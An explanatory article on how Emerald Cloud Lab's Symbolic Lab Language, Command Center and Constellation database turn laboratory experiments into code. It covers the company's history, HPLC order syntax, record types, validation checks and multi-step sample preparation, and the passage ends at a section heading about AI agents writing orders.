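# Symbolic Lab Language and Command Center: how Emerald Cloud Lab turns experiments into code

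## What the language and the application do, from order to result

Emerald Cloud Lab (ECL) is an American company that runs a cloud lab, a shared, highly automated laboratory whose users specify experiments remotely through software. A chemist or biologist mails in samples, or picks materials the lab already stocks, and describes what should happen to them. ECL's staff and instruments do the work, and the measurements appear in the same application the scientist used to write the order. ECL's *See How It Works* calls these steps command, run, explore and analyze.

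Four pieces of software connect scientists to the laboratory. Symbolic Lab Language (SLL) is a library of laboratory commands and data types, and every experiment at ECL is an SLL command. Command Center is the application in which users design experiments, submit them and analyse the results. Constellation is a database of linked records on samples, instruments, experiments and results. Engine manages the laboratory's inventory and gives the staff their instructions.

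### The company

Brian Frezza and D.J. Kleinbaum founded Emerald Therapeutics in 2010 to develop antiviral drugs. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *No Shortcuts to the Lab of the Future*, the research plans required more money and time than were available, and most of the delays came from outside the bench work. A series of mass spectrometry measurements might take days, but waiting for supplies could add a week, troubleshooting the instrument several weeks, and reproducing another scientist's results months. So the group wrote software to manage its instruments from one place, with a database to store everything they produced. It opened the system to outside customers in 2014, and in 2016 Emerald Cloud Lab and Emerald Therapeutics became separate companies.

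The first lab occupied a former post office facility in South San Francisco. Proffitt's *Tour of the Cloud* (2015) reported that it had about $5 million worth of equipment and offered 46 types of experiment. Emerald Cloud Lab (2023) announced a move to Austin, Texas, into a facility it described as 700 percent larger. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the company planned to cut 30 jobs and close its San Francisco offices. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2023) lists a $5 million conversion of an empty shell building at 15500 Wells Port Drive, due for completion in May 2024. In 2026, Emerald Cloud Lab's *Documentation Center* gave the same address and company name, and ECL was hiring for the Austin site that June.

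Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh also hired ECL to build a cloud lab for academic use, which the university planned to open in spring 2024. Two engineers at the university, Arias and Taylor, wrote about their experience with ECL in *Scientific Discovery at the Press of a Button* while they waited for the lab to open. Their paper is one of the few detailed accounts of the service by people who do not work for ECL.

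### Reading an order

SLL extends Wolfram Language, the general programming language behind the mathematics program Mathematica. (Emerald Cloud Lab (2023) opened SLL's source code for research use.) A newcomer needs only a few conventions to read it. A command starts with the name of a function, and the inputs follow in square brackets, so that `Sqrt[16]` gives 4. Curly braces enclose a list. After the inputs come any options, which are named settings, and each one takes the form of a rule: the option's name, an arrow, a value. Quantities carry their units with them. An order can then look like this:

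```
ExperimentHPLC["Sample 1", FlowRate -> 3 Milliliter/Minute]
```

The line combines two examples from Yoshikawa and Sastry's *System and Method for Management, Execution, and Analysis of Laboratory Experiments* (2021), ECL's patent on the system, filed in 2016.

In high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), an instrument pumps a dissolved mixture through a column packed with fine particles. Substances that cling more strongly to the particles come out later, so a detector at the exit records a series of peaks over time. Chemists use HPLC to find out what a sample contains, or to purify it by collecting the liquid in portions as it leaves the column.

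The order above specifies only the flow rate. Yoshikawa and Sastry list 43 parameters for the HPLC function at the time they wrote, including the column, temperature and detector wavelength, and SLL can use rules to fill in whatever the user leaves blank. The command returns a protocol, which is a record of the full parameters for one experiment that has not yet started. Because Wolfram Language treats both code and data as symbolic expressions, the user can pass the reference to that protocol directly to another command, such as one that fetches its data next week or repeats it next year.

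Users type such commands into a Wolfram notebook. Wolfram's *Navigating the Private Cloud Client* describes a notebook as a document made of cells for input, output or plain text. One notebook can therefore hold the order, the scientist's reasons for placing it and, later, a plot of the result.

### Working in Command Center

Users can either use a point-and-click interface or type commands in the notebook, according to Emerald Cloud Lab's *Full Control Over Every Detail*. Typed commands came first. When Proffitt visited in 2015, the application was called the Integrated Software Environment, and its graphical interface was still a few months from release. Frezza told her that "everything in the ECL has to convert to these one-line commands," so under that design the menus and forms are a way of writing SLL.

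Yoshikawa and Sastry show how this could look, screen by screen. The user picks "Compile Experiment" from a menu that also offers to plot data, run a simulation or ship materials, and a list of experiments opens. Their example is a Western blot, which detects a protein using an antibody. Two boxes appear, one for protein samples and one for the antibody, and the user drags samples into them from a list. Next comes a settings form filled in with recommended values. A script panel beside the form shows the SLL command produced by the clicks so far, and editing the command also changes the boxes. If the user changes it to request a transfection, which puts DNA into cells, the boxes ask for DNA and cells instead. When the user sets the separation voltage to 375 volts, they get a warning that this may be too high, but the order still goes through at 375.

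These screens appear only in the patent. Its drawings are schematic and ten years old, so the menus, sample picker and script panel may look different in the current application. *How Emerald Cloud Lab is revolutionizing the laboratory using AWS*, by Smith and Hou, describes desktop and browser versions of that application.

Arias and Taylor found that the graphical tools made getting started easier than they had expected. They write that going further requires a much deeper knowledge of the language and of how the lab's software fits together, and that a background in programming helps. They also recommend prior bench experience, since the software catches many badly formed orders but does not teach good laboratory practice.

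Users can choose materials from a catalogue and supply their own. The Documentation Center lists frequently used public samples, containers and instruments, and has reference pages for the functions and for the types of record in Constellation. For Arias and Taylor's group, which works on structures folded out of DNA, many of the buffers were already in stock, and the manufacturer could send the DNA strands directly to ECL.

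The same application handles the results. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *A Full Workstation for Data Analysis*, it has over 4,500 functions for plotting, analysis and simulation, which users can run by clicking or typing. Frezza complained to Proffitt that every instrument maker ships its own plotting program, which leaves scientists exporting everything to Excel. At ECL, a single plot command is meant to work on any type of data, from a chromatogram to a microscope image. Longer calculations, such as simulations or video analysis, can run on rented Amazon servers through a service called Manifold. Smith and Hou report that ECL also runs about 5,000 scripts a week on Manifold for its own chores, including inventory checks and experiment scheduling.

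### From confirmed to completed

A submitted protocol collects dates as it moves through the lab. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Protocol, HPLC]* defines them for the running example:

| Recorded date | What happened on it |
|---|---|
| DateConfirmed | The protocol first entered processing or a backlog |
| DateEnqueued | ECL accepted the protocol and added it to the queue |
| DateStarted | The protocol left the front of the queue and began to run |
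| DateCompleted | The last step of the run ended |

If the user or the lab cancels a protocol, it gets a DateCanceled. The time between the enqueued and started dates is how long the protocol waited for the lab, and the time between the started and completed dates is how long it spent on the laboratory floor, including idle hours.

Protocols do not seem to run strictly in the order they were submitted. One field in the record, HoldOrder, enforces a protocol's place in line regardless of which resources are free, which would be unnecessary if the order never changed. Another, Priority, reserves a start date and protects the run from interruption by other protocols, which implies that ordinary runs can be interrupted. This fits Arias and Taylor's description, in which the software arranges the work according to which reagents and instruments are available and what the samples need. They add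 that ECL often had only one instrument capable of a given procedure. A user with a hundred samples for such an instrument benefits little from the lab's other equipment.

When a protocol leaves the queue, software that Yoshikawa and Sastry call the orchestration module turns it into instructions for a particular laboratory. The module takes into account where the samples are, which instruments are free and how far apart they are. The user's computer doesn't need this information. The module then issues machine code for the instruments and itemised tasks for people.

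For an HPLC run, the record includes a table of injections in sequence, covering the user's samples, the standards and blanks for comparison, and the flushes that clean the column. It also has fields for the volume of each buffer just before the start and for a photograph of the buffer. A list of checkpoints, each with a start and an end time, shows the user how far the run has got. If ECL aborts the run for technical reasons, the record links to the protocol that replaced it. Data from a finished run go into Constellation, where the chemist opens them. The chemist has to judge whether the separation worked, because DateCompleted only marks the end of the last step.

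### What people do in an automated lab

Emerald Cloud Lab's *Transcend the Lab* uses the word "automated" for manual techniques too. The company lists solid handling, stock solution preparation and freeze-drying as work that its system lets users script in the same way as work done by robots. Manual and robotic work look alike from Command Center, though a person in the lab may be doing the manual work.

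During an HPLC run, the instrument pumps the solvents, controls the column temperature, records the signal and, if the order calls for it, collects the fractions, but someone has to bring it the bottles and samples. ECL's history of the project lists handling delicate labware, moving large buffer bottles and loading samples onto instruments as open problems for robotics. A reporter for The Guardian, who toured the California lab by telepresence robot in September 2022, saw a few staff unwrapping samples that had arrived by post and keeping the instruments loaded, following instructions on screens on their trolleys. In Yoshikawa and Sastry's design, the instructions are interactive checklists on which the operator marks each step as done, enters file names from the instruments and writes notes when something unforeseen happens.

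ECL first hired scientists and laboratory technicians as operators, The Guardian reported, but the work gave them too little to do that was creative. By 2022 most of the operators had come from Amazon and, according to Frezza, were earning twice their old pay. An advertisement on ZipRecruiter's *Cloud Lab Jobs* (2026) offers $20 to $26 an hour for 12.5-hour shifts in Austin and asks for people who can follow detailed written instructions with minimal supervision. Experience in a laboratory or in regulated manufacturing is preferred but not essential. A separate group handles problems that the checklists don't cover. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Scientific Operations Engineer I* advertises posts, including one on nights, for people with at least five years in the life sciences or a similarly regulated field, who will fix code bugs, instrument software faults and set-up errors while customers' experiments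 are running.

ECL relies on people partly by choice. Strateos, a competitor that The Guardian also visited, used magnetic conveyors and robot arms to carry samples into enclosed work cells. But Strateos concentrated on predefined workflows, as Arias and Taylor point out, whereas human operators let ECL offer procedures that have no automated equipment or whose machines cannot work together.

Arias and Taylor lost valuable samples at ECL, some to software faults and some to mishandling by operators. Often neither they nor the company's troubleshooters could find the cause of a failure, so they could only repeat the experiment and hope the rerun revealed something. They also missed having the small checks that a trained scientist makes at the bench without noticing, and they advise anyone moving to a cloud lab to run thorough controls. ECL's answer to such errors is that once a fix is in the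 code, it stays there. Its example is a flow cytometer (an instrument that measures cells one at a time) that works only if someone plugs in a USB dongle before switching it on. That requirement stays in the software after the person who discovered it has left. This is a good argument about known faults, but it doesn't address the undiagnosed failures that troubled Arias and Taylor most.

### How much work goes through the lab

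In their 1,192-page guide to SLL, *Emerald Cloud Lab & Symbolic Lab Language*, Frezza and Kleinbaum (2026) claim that the language had orchestrated over 1 million experimental protocols as of 2025 and that it works with over 400 models of instrument. ECL's home page gives a lower figure, over 200. The book's figure may cover every model the language can control and the home page's only those in the lab, though neither source states this.

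The founders' total of a million protocols also needs caution, because a protocol can be smaller than what a scientist would call an experiment. The HPLC record has separate fields for the protocols that mix, spin, filter and divide the samples beforehand, so one order can produce several protocols. If the total includes these, customers ordered well under a million experiments. No outside body has published a count of the protocols or the experiments.

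## How samples, containers and instruments are recorded

Everything an experiment's code refers to first needs a record in a database, because code can't pick out a bottle by sight as a chemist can. In the order `ExperimentHPLC["Sample 1", FlowRate -> 3 Milliliter/Minute]`, "Sample 1" is the name of a record in the database, Constellation. From that record, the software can look up which vial the sample is in, where the vial is and how much liquid it held at the last measurement.

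Barcodes connect the records to the physical lab. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Constellation Utility Functions* describes one function that turns a record's ID into a two-dimensional barcode for the label, and another that turns a scanned barcode back into the record.

### Models and Objects

In Constellation, a Model is the record of what all things of one kind share, and an Object is the record of one particular thing. If the lab has six bottles of the same buffer, Constellation has one Model for the buffer and six Objects, each linked to that Model. ECL's documentation also uses "object" loosely for any record, including Models.

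For reagents, Emerald Cloud Lab's *Model[Sample]* lists fields for composition, purity grade, hazards, shelf life and the suppliers' products. The fields in Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Sample]* include things that differ from bottle to bottle, such as the container, the batch number and the date someone first opened the packaging. Some properties appear in both records but mean different things:

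| Property | In the Model | In the Object |
|---|---|---|
| Density | The known density at room temperature | The most recent measurement |
| Storage condition | The default for the product | The current condition for this sample |
| Sterility | The product arrives sterile from the manufacturer | This sample is sterile |
| Freedom from DNA and RNA | The manufacturer tested the product | This sample currently counts as uncontaminated |

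Once someone has put a pipette into a bottle, the manufacturer's test is no longer good evidence that the contents are clean, so the bottle needs its own entry.

An order can refer to either kind of record. For example, the option ChromatographyInstrument accepts a Model or an Object of an HPLC instrument, according to Emerald Cloud Lab. A scientist can name the Model if any of several identical machines will do, or the Object to repeat a measurement on the same machine. With reagents, this flexibility means another experiment could use up a bottle someone was saving. Turning on a sample's Restricted field prevents this by allowing only orders that name that particular sample to use it.

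### Types, fields and inheritance

Every record has a type, which determines the fields it can have. A field is a named slot for a value or a link to another record. In Emerald Cloud Lab's *Working With Constellation Objects*, for example, ethanol's MolecularWeight field contains 46.07 grams per mole. A chromatography record has fields for absorbance and pressure, while a sample record has fields for volume and storage.

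Types can have subtypes. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object Ontology* illustrates them with a mass spectrometer named Sparkey. A mass spectrometer turns molecules into ions and measures their mass relative to their charge, from which chemists work out molecular weights. Sparkey's full reference runs from the general to the particular:

```
Object[Instrument, MassSpectrometer, "Sparkey"]
```

Sparkey is a mass spectrometer, so it has fields such as MinMass and MaxMass, the lightest and heaviest masses it can detect. It also inherits fields such as DateInstalled and Manufacturer from the parent type, Object[Instrument], which also apply to other instruments, such as centrifuges. A script can therefore list the installation dates of all the instruments without separate code for each kind.

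Sparkey's mass range is stored in the record for its Model, not in its own. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Instrument, MassSpectrometer]* classes MinMass and MaxMass as computable fields, so the software follows the link to the instrument's Model and reads the values there. Any correction or mistake in the Model's range therefore applies to every spectrometer of that make. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Instrument]* also gives every instrument a computable field for whether its computer needs a security dongle, like the one in the company's flow cytometer story.

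A single subtype can cover machines that work differently. The mass spectrometer Sparkey uses a laser to knock molecules off a plate, whereas others spray the sample through a charged capillary. The subtype has fields for both laser power and capillary voltage, so any one machine's record will probably have blanks.

### Following links

Each sample's record locates it by linking to its container. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Container]* lists what is in each position and logs items moved in and out. Containers can sit inside other containers or on instruments, and ECL classes its sites as a type of container, so a script can in principle follow the links from one well of a plate to the building.

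Links also connect a result to the conditions under which the lab produced it. ECL's own example starts with a measurement and asks how warm the room was at the time. The user finds out in two steps:

1. From the data record, follow the Protocol field to the protocol that generated the data.
2. From the protocol, follow the EnvironmentalData field to the readings that the sensor nearest the instrument took during the run.

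Both steps fit into one line of code. For a chromatography record with the invented name "Run 12", it would be:

```
Download[Object[Data, Chromatography, "Run 12"], Protocol[EnvironmentalData]]
```

The line returns links to the readings. In Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Protocol, MeasurepH]*, the record for a pH measurement, the same field covers both temperature and humidity. The readings are data records too. They link to the sensor that took them, and Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Sensor]* has fields for that sensor's calibrations. Someone who suspects that a warm room spoiled a measurement can also check whether the thermometer was reliable.

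### Download, Upload and Search

To read a record with Download, the user names the record and the fields wanted, and can follow several links in one request. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *Download*, the user can also supply a past date to get the record as it was then. A chemist could use this to check a reagent's storage condition on the day of a run, even if somebody has changed it since.

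Upload writes records. If the user supplies a type, Upload creates a new record, and if the user supplies an existing record, Upload changes it. Fields that hold lists need more care, because a new value could either join the old ones or take their place. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Upload* requires the user to specify which. Suppose a sample already has the tag "batch A":

| Instruction | Tags afterwards |
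|---|---|
| `Append[Tags] -> {"stability study"}` | "batch A", "stability study" |
| `Replace[Tags] -> {"stability study"}` | "stability study" |

A third instruction, Erase, deletes particular rows. Upload applies changes in order, so a Replace that comes after an Append also removes the value the Append added.

If a change is invalid, Upload returns `$Failed` with a message giving the reason. It rejects types that don't exist, fields the type doesn't have and changes the user has no permission to make. It also rejects values that don't match the field's pattern, a formal description of what the field accepts. For example, a sample's volume must be zero or more, so uploading minus 5 milliliters would fail. Uploading a new MaxMass to Sparkey's record would also fail, because that field is computable. The function ValidUploadQ checks whether an upload would succeed without carrying it out.

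Search finds records of a given type that meet certain conditions:

```
Search[Object[Sample], Status == Available && Volume > 10 Milliliter]
```

This search finds samples in active use with more than 10 milliliters on record. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *Explore the Network of Information*, the results can come from the user's own records, those shared within the user's organisation and those that others have published on the system. A search for a broad type includes its subtypes by default, so a search for instruments will also find Sparkey. Computable fields are not searchable, according to Emerald Cloud Lab's *Search*, but conditions can follow links. To find a spectrometer that can detect a certain mass, for example, the user has to put the condition on the linked Model, where the mass range is recorded.

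### The size of the type system

In April 2026, Emerald Cloud Lab's *Types* gave these counts for some of the larger categories of Object:

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Instruments | 135 |
| Protocols | 121 |
| Qualifications | 91 |
| Data | 75 |
| Containers | 55 |
| Unit operations | 46 |
| Maintenance | 43 |

A qualification is a test of whether an instrument or experiment still performs as it should, and a unit operation is a single step in a protocol. The list also includes bills, incoming packages, troubleshooting cases, video streams from the lab and scientific journals. The same database therefore records both the laboratory's operations and its experiments.

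These numbers are counts of record categories. All mass spectrometers share one subtype, however many machines or makes the lab has, so 135 instrument subtypes could fit either of ECL's published figures for instrument models (over 200 and over 400). ECL does not necessarily offer 121 different experiments, because some protocol types cover routine tasks such as weighing or photographing a sample, and in 2022 Emerald Cloud Lab's *Object[Data]* referred to both an Incubate protocol and one called IncubateOld.

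### Tracing a result

The links are most useful when a result looks wrong. Suppose an HPLC run shows an unexpected peak. The data record links to the protocol, the instrument, the samples and the raw data file. If the lab divided a sample first, the record also links to the portion that was measured.

From there the chemist can check several explanations:

- **The settings.** Protocol records can store the options exactly as the user entered them, next to the final values after the software filled in the rest. An unwanted default would show up in the comparison. The records also link to reports of errors during the run.
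- **The instrument.** Its record has logs of maintenance and of qualification results. If ECL postponed a qualification, another log has the original and revised due dates, the person responsible and the reason.
- **The sample.** Its record has dated logs of transfers, changes of location and changes of storage condition, each with a responsible party.

A scientist who has never visited the lab can look all this up without asking the staff. The database also keeps a history of edits. Emerald Cloud Lab's *ObjectLog* describes a table showing who changed a record, when, and which fields they changed. People can revise that log too, but the table has columns for the date and author of each revision.

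All this evidence comes from ECL's documentation, which shows that the fields exist but not how consistently staff and instruments fill them in. Many of the field lists date from 2022, and the sample field list dates from July 2024, so current records may differ in detail.

### When the record and the sample disagree

A sample's record can pass every check and still be wrong about the liquid in the tube. The Volume field contains the most recent measurement, which may be out of date if some of the sample has since evaporated. The transfer logs have a column for the target amount, so if a pipette draws up air, the log still shows the volume the protocol specified. Measuring the volume again after the experiment would reveal the shortfall, but one of ECL's methods uses ultrasound to measure the distance to the liquid, and vapours from some samples interfere with the reading. Sample records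 have a field to mark these samples.

Patterns are better at catching impossible values than mistaken ones. The pH in a reagent's Model must lie between 0 and 14, but the pattern for a sample's measured pH only requires a number, so it would accept 70 entered by mistake for 7.0. If someone swapped the labels on two tubes, both records would remain valid, and every later result from either tube would have a complete but false history. Samples can also go missing, and their records have a field for the date someone marked them as missing.

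The links in such a history lead only to what a person, an instrument or a sensor recorded, so the history may miss a clumsy movement during a transfer. Arias and Taylor's unexplained failures at ECL are a reminder that these records can be incomplete.

The fixed set of types causes a different difficulty, because Upload rejects any field that a type doesn't already have. The sample record has a field, Pungent, for whether a sample has a strong odour, but no field for a change in smell. ECL accommodates some awkward cases, for instance by providing a type for proprietary mixtures whose formulation is unknown and by letting users add their own tags. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Emerald Cloud Files* describes how to store images and PDFs in Constellation and link them to records, and such a file could hold a longer note. But Search cannot use fields that contain these files as conditions, so a colleague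 looking for the same problem a year later would have to know which file to open.

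## How to write an experiment and have it checked

To write an experiment, a user first has to find the right function and learn its settings. Emerald Cloud Lab divides its documentation into Functions, Types and Objects. A chemist planning an HPLC run might use the function's page to write the experiment, the protocol type's page to see what the run will record, and the object catalogue to choose a solvent.

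Emerald Cloud Lab's *Running Experiments* lists more than 100 experiment functions, grouped by technique. Some perform a whole analysis, such as sequencing DNA, and others do a single task, such as grinding a solid or spinning a tube. Scripts can also use the general commands of Wolfram Language, according to Emerald Cloud Lab's *Functions*, so a script can calculate a setting before using it in an order.

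### What a help page contains

Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentHPLC* begins with the function's input (samples) and output (a protocol). It then explains HPLC, outlines the procedure in ten steps, and shows diagrams of 13 instrument models. Next, it lists the options, example calls, suitable containers, ways to process the data, and errors and warnings. The page ends with practical problems, such as particles in a sample that block the flow.

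The options take up most of the page. Each has a description, a default value and a pattern. If the default is Automatic, there is usually also a rule for calculating the setting. The entry for FlowRate, slightly simplified, contains:

| Part of the entry | FlowRate |
|---|---|
| Description | The speed of the solvent through the pump. If the user gives several times and speeds, the flow changes steadily between them |
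| Default | Automatic |
| Rule for the default | Use the flow rate in the user's saved gradient, if the order names one. Otherwise use the column's nominal rate, or a lower one if the guard column or instrument requires it. If the column has no nominal rate, use 1 milliliter per minute |
| Pattern | Between 0 and 200 milliliters per minute, or a list of times and flow rates |

The page gives each pattern in words and in code. The code for the first half of this one is `RangeP[0*(Milliliter/Minute), 200*(Milliliter/Minute)]`, which means any value between those limits. The limits have units, so the user has to write `3 Milliliter/Minute`, not just `3`. Many options also accept Null, which means the setting doesn't apply. Some, including FlowRate, can have a different value for each sample in the order.

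### An order that names only the sample

The shortest HPLC order leaves every option at its default. This example and the longer ones below are illustrations built from documented functions and options:

```
ExperimentHPLC[Object[Sample, "Sample 1"]]
```

SLL then has to work out the rest. Some of the rules lead to a definite answer:

| Setting | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Analytical | The order has no settings for collecting fractions, so the instrument only measures the sample |
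| InjectionVolume | 10 microliters | An analytical run uses 10 microliters or 90 percent of the available sample, whichever is less. A tube with only 8 microliters would supply 7.2 |
| ColumnTemperature | Ambient | The order gives no temperature, so the instrument doesn't heat or cool the column |

The buffers depend on the type of separation. In reverse-phase HPLC, the column's packing is non-polar, and the solvent starts out polar and becomes less polar during the run. For this type, SLL sets buffer A to water and buffer B to acetonitrile, an organic solvent.

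A reader can't predict the column or the instrument from the help page, because the rules are circular. Column and SeparationMode each depend on the other, and so do Instrument and Detector. SLL must resolve these dependencies somehow, but the rules don't show how.

The user can see the settings an order would use by running ExperimentHPLCOptions on the same sample. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *Calculating Experiment Options*, it belongs to a family of functions that return these settings with every Automatic replaced by an actual value. The version for protein chromatography can show them as a list or a table, according to Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentFPLCOptions*.

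A standard is a known substance that shows whether the column and detector are working properly. According to the documentation, SLL adds one only if the user sets an option for standards or lists a standard in the table of injections. The short order above therefore seems to run without one, although Arias and Taylor advise using thorough controls in a cloud lab.

### Adding a gradient and collecting fractions

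A chemist who wants to purify the sample needs more control. The next order changes the solvent mixture and the flow rate over 30 minutes and collects the separated substances:

```
ExperimentHPLC[
  Object[Sample, "Sample 1"],
  GradientA -> {{0 Minute, 10 Percent}, {30 Minute, 90 Percent}},
  FlowRate -> {{0 Minute, 0.3 Milliliter/Minute},
               {30 Minute, 0.5 Milliliter/Minute}},
  CollectFractions -> True,
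  InjectionVolume -> 400 Microliter,
  AbsorbanceWavelength -> 260 Nanometer
]
```

GradientA is the percentage of buffer A in the solvent. It rises from 10 to 90 percent over the run, reaching 50 percent after 15 minutes. The user doesn't need to set GradientB because SLL makes the buffers add up to 100 percent, so buffer B falls from 90 to 10 percent.

The flow rate rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.5 milliliters per minute, averaging 0.4, so the 30-minute gradient uses 0.4 × 30 = 12 milliliters of solvent. Slightly more than half of that, about 6.4 milliliters, is buffer A, because the flow is fastest when buffer A makes up most of the mixture. Preparing the column beforehand and flushing it afterwards take extra solvent.

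Collecting fractions also changes the scale. SLL sets Scale to SemiPreparative for injections of 500 microliters or less and to Preparative for larger ones. This order injects 400 microliters, so its scale is SemiPreparative. At either scale, SLL limits the choice to instruments that can collect fractions.

The user hasn't specified when to collect fractions, so further defaults apply. For a gradient with two time points, the collection window covers the whole gradient, here from 0 to 30 minutes. If the detector measures a single wavelength, the instrument collects liquid whenever the absorbance is above 500 milli-absorbance units. The order specifies 260 nanometers because ECL lists an error for orders that collect fractions without a single detection wavelength.

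### Checking an order before submission

Emerald Cloud Lab's *ValidExperimentHPLCQ* describes a function that tests the samples and settings and returns true or false. Its example of an invalid order is a gradient whose buffers add up to more than 100 percent. The user can also display every test, which helps when the answer is false. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Validating Experiments* lists similar functions for most other experiments. ExperimentFreezeCells and ExperimentLyseCells are in ECL's catalogue but not in this list or in the list of functions that calculate options.

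ECL also has preview functions, but some show nothing. The preview for LC-MS (liquid chromatography combined with mass spectrometry) is always Null, and Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentLCMSPreview* recommends the options and validity functions instead. The LC-MS options function can also display potential problems with the order, according to Emerald Cloud Lab's *ExperimentLCMSOptions*. Other previews, described in Emerald Cloud Lab's *Preview Analysis*, work on data from experiments that have already run.

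Before submitting an HPLC order, a user can inspect its settings with the options function and check whether it passes ECL's tests with the validity function. ECL's documentation does not describe either function as predicting the chromatogram or the price, and it lists Physical Simulations as a separate category.

### Errors and warnings

In September 2025, the ExperimentHPLC page listed 165 cases that produce a message, under 132 message names. Four of them show how varied the checks are:

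| Message | Kind of problem | When it appears |
|---|---|---|
| IncompatibleFlowRate | Physical limit | The flow rate is higher than the instrument can handle |
| ConflictScaleAndCollectFractions | Contradiction | The user sets Scale to Analytical but also asks for fractions |
| ObjectDoesNotExist | Missing sample | The order names a sample or container that isn't in the database |
| HPLCGradientNotReequilibrated | Warning | The solvent doesn't return to its starting mixture before the next injection |

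Patterns alone can't catch the flow-rate error. The pattern for FlowRate accepts anything up to 200 milliliters per minute, whichever instrument the user chooses. SLL can apply the tighter limit only once the instrument is set. Other messages depend on the sample's record, such as the errors for solid or discarded samples.

Errors presumably stop an order, since ECL describes one error as an exception. If the injection is larger than the available sample, SLL will "throw error but continue." Warnings are for orders that can go ahead, sometimes with a changed setting. For example, if a detector can't take readings at exactly the requested rate, SLL adjusts the rate and warns the user.

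ECL gives a warning rather than an error if the column temperature is outside the range the column can tolerate, or if the column is meant for a different type of separation. A script that stops for errors but ignores warnings could therefore run an experiment that damages the column or fails to separate the sample.

### A valid order can still be a bad experiment

The purification order above has a flaw that these checks may not catch. If SLL selects reverse phase, buffer A is water and buffer B is acetonitrile. The run would then go from 90 percent acetonitrile to 90 percent water, which is backwards. Acetonitrile washes substances off a reverse-phase column, so most of them would probably come out together near the start.

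The percentages come from ECL's explanation of GradientA, where they illustrate the arithmetic. They are valid values, and none of the 132 messages is about a gradient's direction. For reverse phase, the chemist could use the same percentages for GradientB instead, so that the acetonitrile increases. The order would also need a final step that returns the column to its starting mixture, or the next injection would begin under the wrong conditions.

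The threshold for collecting fractions could also cause the chemist to lose the product. Suppose the product's peak is 300 milli-absorbance units high. The default threshold is 500, so the instrument would send the product to waste, even though the order was valid and the software followed it correctly. A small test run could show the height of the peak before the chemist commits the rest of the sample.

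ECL warns about some of these problems in the "Possible Issues" section of the help page. It advises users to:

- filter samples and buffers, because particles can raise the pressure too far;
- think about the final solvent, because the column will stay in it during storage;
- consider a guard column, a short protective column that catches contaminants;
- compare standards over time to see whether the column is wearing out.

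Only some of this advice can become an automatic check. SLL can compare a column's storage solvent with the solvents in the order, but it can't determine from the settings alone whether a sample contains particles.

### Experiments with several steps

Many samples need preparation before a measurement. Emerald Cloud Lab's *Unit Operations* includes steps for this, such as Transfer, Filter, Incubate, Centrifuge and Wait. The user puts the steps in a list, and a function such as ExperimentSamplePreparation turns the list into a protocol.

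Later steps often need something that doesn't exist when the user writes the code. For example, if the first step makes a diluted sample, that sample has no database record yet to use in the second step. The user can instead give the sample a label, a piece of text that later steps use in place of a record.

Suppose a chemist wants to dilute a sample a hundredfold and put some of it in a fresh tube:

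```
ExperimentSamplePreparation[{
  SerialDilute[
    Source -> Object[Sample, "Sample 1"],
    SerialDilutionFactors -> {10, 10},
    FinalVolume -> {10 Milliliter, 10 Milliliter},
    Diluent -> Model[Sample, "Milli-Q water"],
    SampleOutLabel -> {"tenfold", "hundredfold"}
  ],
  Transfer[
    Source -> "hundredfold",
    Destination -> Model[Container, Vessel, "50mL Tube"],
    Amount -> 5 Milliliter,
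    DestinationLabel -> "test portion"
  ]
}]
```

A serial dilution dilutes the sample repeatedly, each time starting from the previous result. For each tenfold step here, the lab needs 10 ÷ 10 = 1 milliliter of the more concentrated liquid and 9 milliliters of water. If the original contains 1 milligram per milliliter, the concentrations are:

| Step | Mixture | Concentration |
|---|---|---|
| First dilution | 1 milliliter of the original and 9 of water | 0.1 milligrams per milliliter |
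| Second dilution | 1 milliliter of the first dilution and 9 of water | 0.01 milligrams per milliliter |

The first dilution ends up with 9 milliliters, because 1 milliliter goes into the second. The second has 10 milliliters until the Transfer step moves half of it to the new tube. That tube has the label "test portion", so another step could use it.

SerialDilute mixes the liquid after each dilution by default. It can also choose the diluent, using the solvent in the sample's record or, if none is listed, purified water. Water could be a problem for a protein that needs a particular buffer, since it would dilute the buffer along with the protein.

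The example sets the dilution factors because the documentation is inconsistent about them. Emerald Cloud Lab's *SerialDilute* gives a default factor of 10 but also warns of an error if the user supplies neither the factors nor the target concentrations. The page lists no messages, so a user would have to test the order to find out which statement is right.

Users can also label materials the lab has yet to find or make. In the LabelSample step, the user requests an amount of a reagent and gives it a label. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *LabelSample*, the lab can then use an existing sample, buy one from ECL's stock, transfer some into a suitable container, or prepare the solution. Emerald Cloud Lab's *LabelContainer* describes a similar step for empty containers.

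If the user specifies an amount, LabelSample normally treats it as exact, with a tolerance of 1 percent. A request for 9 milliliters therefore means between 8.91 and 9.09 milliliters. The lab has to measure out that portion first, which is unnecessary work if the user only needs a bottle to draw from. Setting ExactAmount to False lets the lab use any sample that contains at least the requested amount.

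### Choosing a person or a robot

The Preparation option determines whether an operator or a robotic liquid handler performs a step. The default is Automatic, but the user can choose Manual or Robotic. According to Emerald Cloud Lab's *Experiment*, the robots can handle volumes from 1 microliter to 50 milliliters. Operators can handle up to 20 liters, as well as solids. Every volume in the dilution example is within both ranges.

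Some requirements determine whether a robot or a person does the work. Only the robots allow certain fine controls, such as the speed at which the pipette releases liquid, but a user who needs to choose where a transfer takes place, for instance in a fume hood or in a glove box that keeps out air, has to have it done manually. Both of the robot models ECL describes can shake and filter samples, but only one has access to a centrifuge.

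A list can also mix manual and robotic steps. The Experiment function sorts them into manual and robotic groups and creates a Script, a record that runs the groups as separate protocols. A list that switches repeatedly between people and robots may therefore need several handovers, each of which could add waiting time. A user who doesn't mind whether a person or a robot does a step could avoid some handovers by choosing the same method for neighbouring steps.

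## What changes when programs and AI agents write the code

A script can produce a hundred SLL orders, and a language model can draft one from a sentence of English.

### The case for experiments as text

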